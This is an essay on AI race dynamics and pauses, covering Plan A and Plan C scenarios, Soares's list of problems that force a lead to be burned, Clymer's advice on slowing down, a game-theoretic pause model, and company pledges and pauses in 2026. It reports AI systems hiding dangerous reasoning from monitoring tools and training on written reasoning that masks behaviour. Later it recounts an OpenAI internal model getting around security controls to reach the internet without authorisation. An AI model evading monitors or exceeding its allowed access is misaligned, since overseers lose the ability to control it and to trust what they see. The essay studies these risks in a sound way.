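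Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also calls that ending a "hail mary pass", a desperate last attempt, and considers Plan C roughly the same scenario with slightly more awareness of the danger. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who doubts even Plan A. Soares expects people working with AI systems on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people are unlikely to accept it. He sees some hope that evidence gathered under Plan A would persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown. Plan C would leave only a few months to gather that evidence and act on it.

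Nobody has worked out Plan C in as much detail as Plan A. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said that the shorter scenarios for the other plans end without a definite outcome.

### How quickly could a leader use up a few months?

In 2017 Soares wrote a list of problems that could force a leading team to stop and rebuild its system. He later published it as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagines a company that could have its AI improving itself within a year if it ignored safety. The company then discovers, for example, that:

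- it wants an alarm for dangerous thoughts, but nobody can tell what the system is thinking, or the system's internal language changes faster than the monitoring tools can follow;
- it tries to stop the system from thinking about how to deceive people, and the system loses its ability to ask useful questions;
- it wants to give the system a new goal, but can only do so through huge numbers of training examples, which don't exist for that goal;
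- it has to put the system where hostile people can reach it, and the system turns out to be easy to trick.

Soares expects many of these repairs to take months, because a change to one part of a large trained system can break another part. He also warns that a team that finds a problem can make the warning signs disappear without fixing the cause. Its detectors then no longer pick up the problem, even though the system is still dangerous.

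When he published the list, Soares worried that it made the situation look too good. He now expects something more basic to go wrong. The team's tools might reveal that the system is trying to kill everyone, and the team might have no idea how to change this. If the team trained the system to stop setting off the tools, the system might learn to think such thoughts where the tools can't detect them.

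Developers today face a version of this problem, because they monitor models partly by reading the models' written reasoning. In November 2026, Redwood Research wrote in a post that it couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind deliberately trains its models on that reasoning. Such training could make the reasoning look better without changing what the models do.

According to an introduction to the list, Soares and Yudkowsky believe a careful group needs more than a year's lead and must keep its methods secret to avoid losing that lead at once. If they are right, no company in 2026 was far enough ahead. Their estimate depends on how much of the work must wait until the system is dangerous, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. A developer can begin some items on the list, such as making a system easier to monitor, years earlier.

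### When to slow down, and when to let a rival win

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), AI safety researcher Clymer advises Magma, an imaginary responsible company within a few months of the frontier, to advance its AI at almost full speed at first. He says safety work shouldn't slow the company by more than about 5% until AI makes software research about three times as fast. He considers the direct danger of the early systems low, and expects that other companies would ignore a slowdown.

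Moving fast early on also gives the company more capable AI sooner, which can help with safety research. If AI assistance makes that research ten times faster for eight months, the company makes more than six years of ordinary progress in that time. A leader will get much less research done if it uses up its lead before it has such assistants, but if it waits too long, it will be relying on assistants that are themselves dangerous.

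This is compatible with Gan's results, even though one recommends speed and the other an early halt. The takeoff in Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is probably at or beyond the point where Clymer would consider slowing down. Both would have the leader use its lead time around the start of the takeoff. Plan C in *AI 2040* pauses when AI is about to take over research completely, which may be somewhat late.

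Clymer thinks that after that point, Magma should always choose a long pause together with other developers if one is possible. If it isn't, he thinks Magma should stay in the leading group if it is already there and try to automate its research safely, since it can do useful safety work and still drop out later. If Magma is far behind, it should consider what he calls "self-destruction", which means letting the others overtake it for good.

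A company in that position might stop all capability work and move its chips and staff to alignment research. Stopping could also make its warnings to governments more credible, because a company that keeps racing while it asks for regulation looks as if it wants to slow the leader and catch up. Clymer thinks a laggard has to do this early. If it is six months behind a reckless leader that is about to automate its research, it may have only a few months left to influence what happens.

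On this view, a follower, rather than the leader, should give up its position. A careless follower that did so would remove one source of risk. But Clymer's plan is for responsible companies, and if a responsible follower dropped out, the careless ones would still be competing. One commenter thought that if Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek shut down, the other developers would ignore it. The same commenter gave about a 15% chance that other important developers would listen if OpenAI, then in the lead, stopped and announced that it had built something it couldn't contain. Clymer says he holds this part of his advice weakly.

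### If the follower pauses too

A joint pause avoids the trade-off, because the lead stays the same while both sides do safety research. The difficulty is that either side might secretly continue. Gan's model of an agreement between two countries gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side finds out too late, but only 1 if it finds out in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches

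(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%.

At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover a cheating follower, because the follower needs that long to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.7 months, although neither side's AI has changed. As this time shrinks, inspectors have to work much faster to keep the same 32% chance. With Gan's numbers, they cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months.

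Inspections at half the price would extend the limit to 31.8 months. If both countries also agreed to do the same amount of safety research, and could verify it, the limit would be 25.5 months at the original price. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040. The payoffs and inspection costs are all invented, so the exact month means little, but a pause that doesn't restrict chip production does get harder to enforce every year.

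In the model, the prospects for an agreement are much worse when the countries are nearly level. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind, the agreement can't begin at the original inspection price, but it can at half that price.

### What the companies promised about rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

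If every follower kept such a promise, the leader could spend as long as it liked on safety, because no one would overtake it. But each follower decides for itself whether the leader shares its values and whether the leader is close. By November 2026, some forecasters expected superhuman AI researchers within about a year and thought Anthropic was the most likely to develop them. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's essay that month by proposing industry-wide standards, but did not offer to stop competing.

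Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version of the company's policy dropped this pledge in February. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition is consistent with the break-even table, in which a short lead makes a halt harder to justify. But several companies are within a few months of one another, so a significant lead may never exist, and a company can keep such a promise for years without ever pausing. The two promises would work better together, because a follower that joined the leader would also give the leader room to pause.

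### What they did in 2026

The first pauses of the year followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run of that kind. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the mood in August to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car. The most important difference, which Siegler partly acknowledges, is that drivers may not overtake behind a safety car, whereas the AI companies had no formal agreement.

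On 12 September, Amodei called for such an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry and, eventually, cooperation between countries. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Altman almost immediately agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Musk also supported the idea, and President Trump was sceptical. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that each company should set its own safe pace. In their replies, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg did not commit their companies to a particular speed.

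Later in September, one of OpenAI's internal models got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and later said that this had hurt it competitively but didn't say by how much, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

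A pause in training delays the next system and so makes T_L later. Cancelling a release doesn't change T_L, because the company already has the model and could still use it for research. It may even lengthen the lead, since followers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't access.

In November, Anthropic made a more deliberate choice to put off pre-training its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei says no incident caused the delay. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work. If the results don't satisfy the company by January, it will wait longer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that smaller research projects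 are continuing, which will make up for some of the delay.

爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the six-week pause with the gaps between American companies, which are usually only a few months. By one measure, Anthropic led OpenAI by about two months in early November, so six weeks would be most of its lead. Anthropic's February policy hardly required it to pause with a lead that small. The company did more than it had promised, but it had just raised $81.3 billion from new shareholders and could more easily afford to.

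Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, UA.News reports. The article also cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down could suit the companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. If so, spending a lead may cost a company less money than people assume, at least for a few weeks, though the share price is little evidence about a six-month halt.

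Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants American law to require a similar wait, initially of about 60 to 90 days, with limited exceptions for safety work. Gan tests a rule of this kind, which requires research to use a model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own system from 75% to 68%, but raises total risk from 80% to 87% when a foreign follower ignores it. Fourteen days is probably too short to change either risk much. A law would solve part of the problem by binding Anthropic's American rivals too, but it wouldn't bind a foreign follower.

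On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise the limit step by step as their safety methods improved. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). But the company didn't say what role governments should have, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

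Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because doing so might break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would still have to define what it restricts. In November, Westover and Sheffield of Redwood Research discussed how to define "capabilities activities" for a rule that limits the computing power companies use to improve their AI. This is hard because some work, such as improving training environments, can make a model both safer and more capable.

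### Did the followers gain ground?

OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with Anthropic in September. Google then almost caught up with them, and Anthropic moved five points ahead in November. OpenAI was nearly level again by the end of that month, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The September pause and the cancelled model probably contributed to this, as OpenAI's remark about a competitive disadvantage suggests. But first place had been changing hands about every seven weeks long before anyone paused, and Google must have done much of the work on Gemini 4 before September. A pause of a few weeks is also hard to detect in the index, because six weeks of progress at the usual 15 points a year is less than two points, and a single release can move a company by five or ten.

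The companies further behind, including Meta and xAI, made no obvious gains, so if anyone benefited from OpenAI's pause, it was mainly Anthropic and Google.

Whether that made the world less safe depends on how careful those two are. Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Redwood Research's Westover and Kaufman replied in November that the company's reports don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control. This doesn't show that the models are dangerous, but it means outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's pause let a safer or a less safe developer gain ground.

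It is too early to tell whether followers can use Anthropic's own six-week delay to catch up, because the model it postponed would not have come out until 2027 even without the delay.
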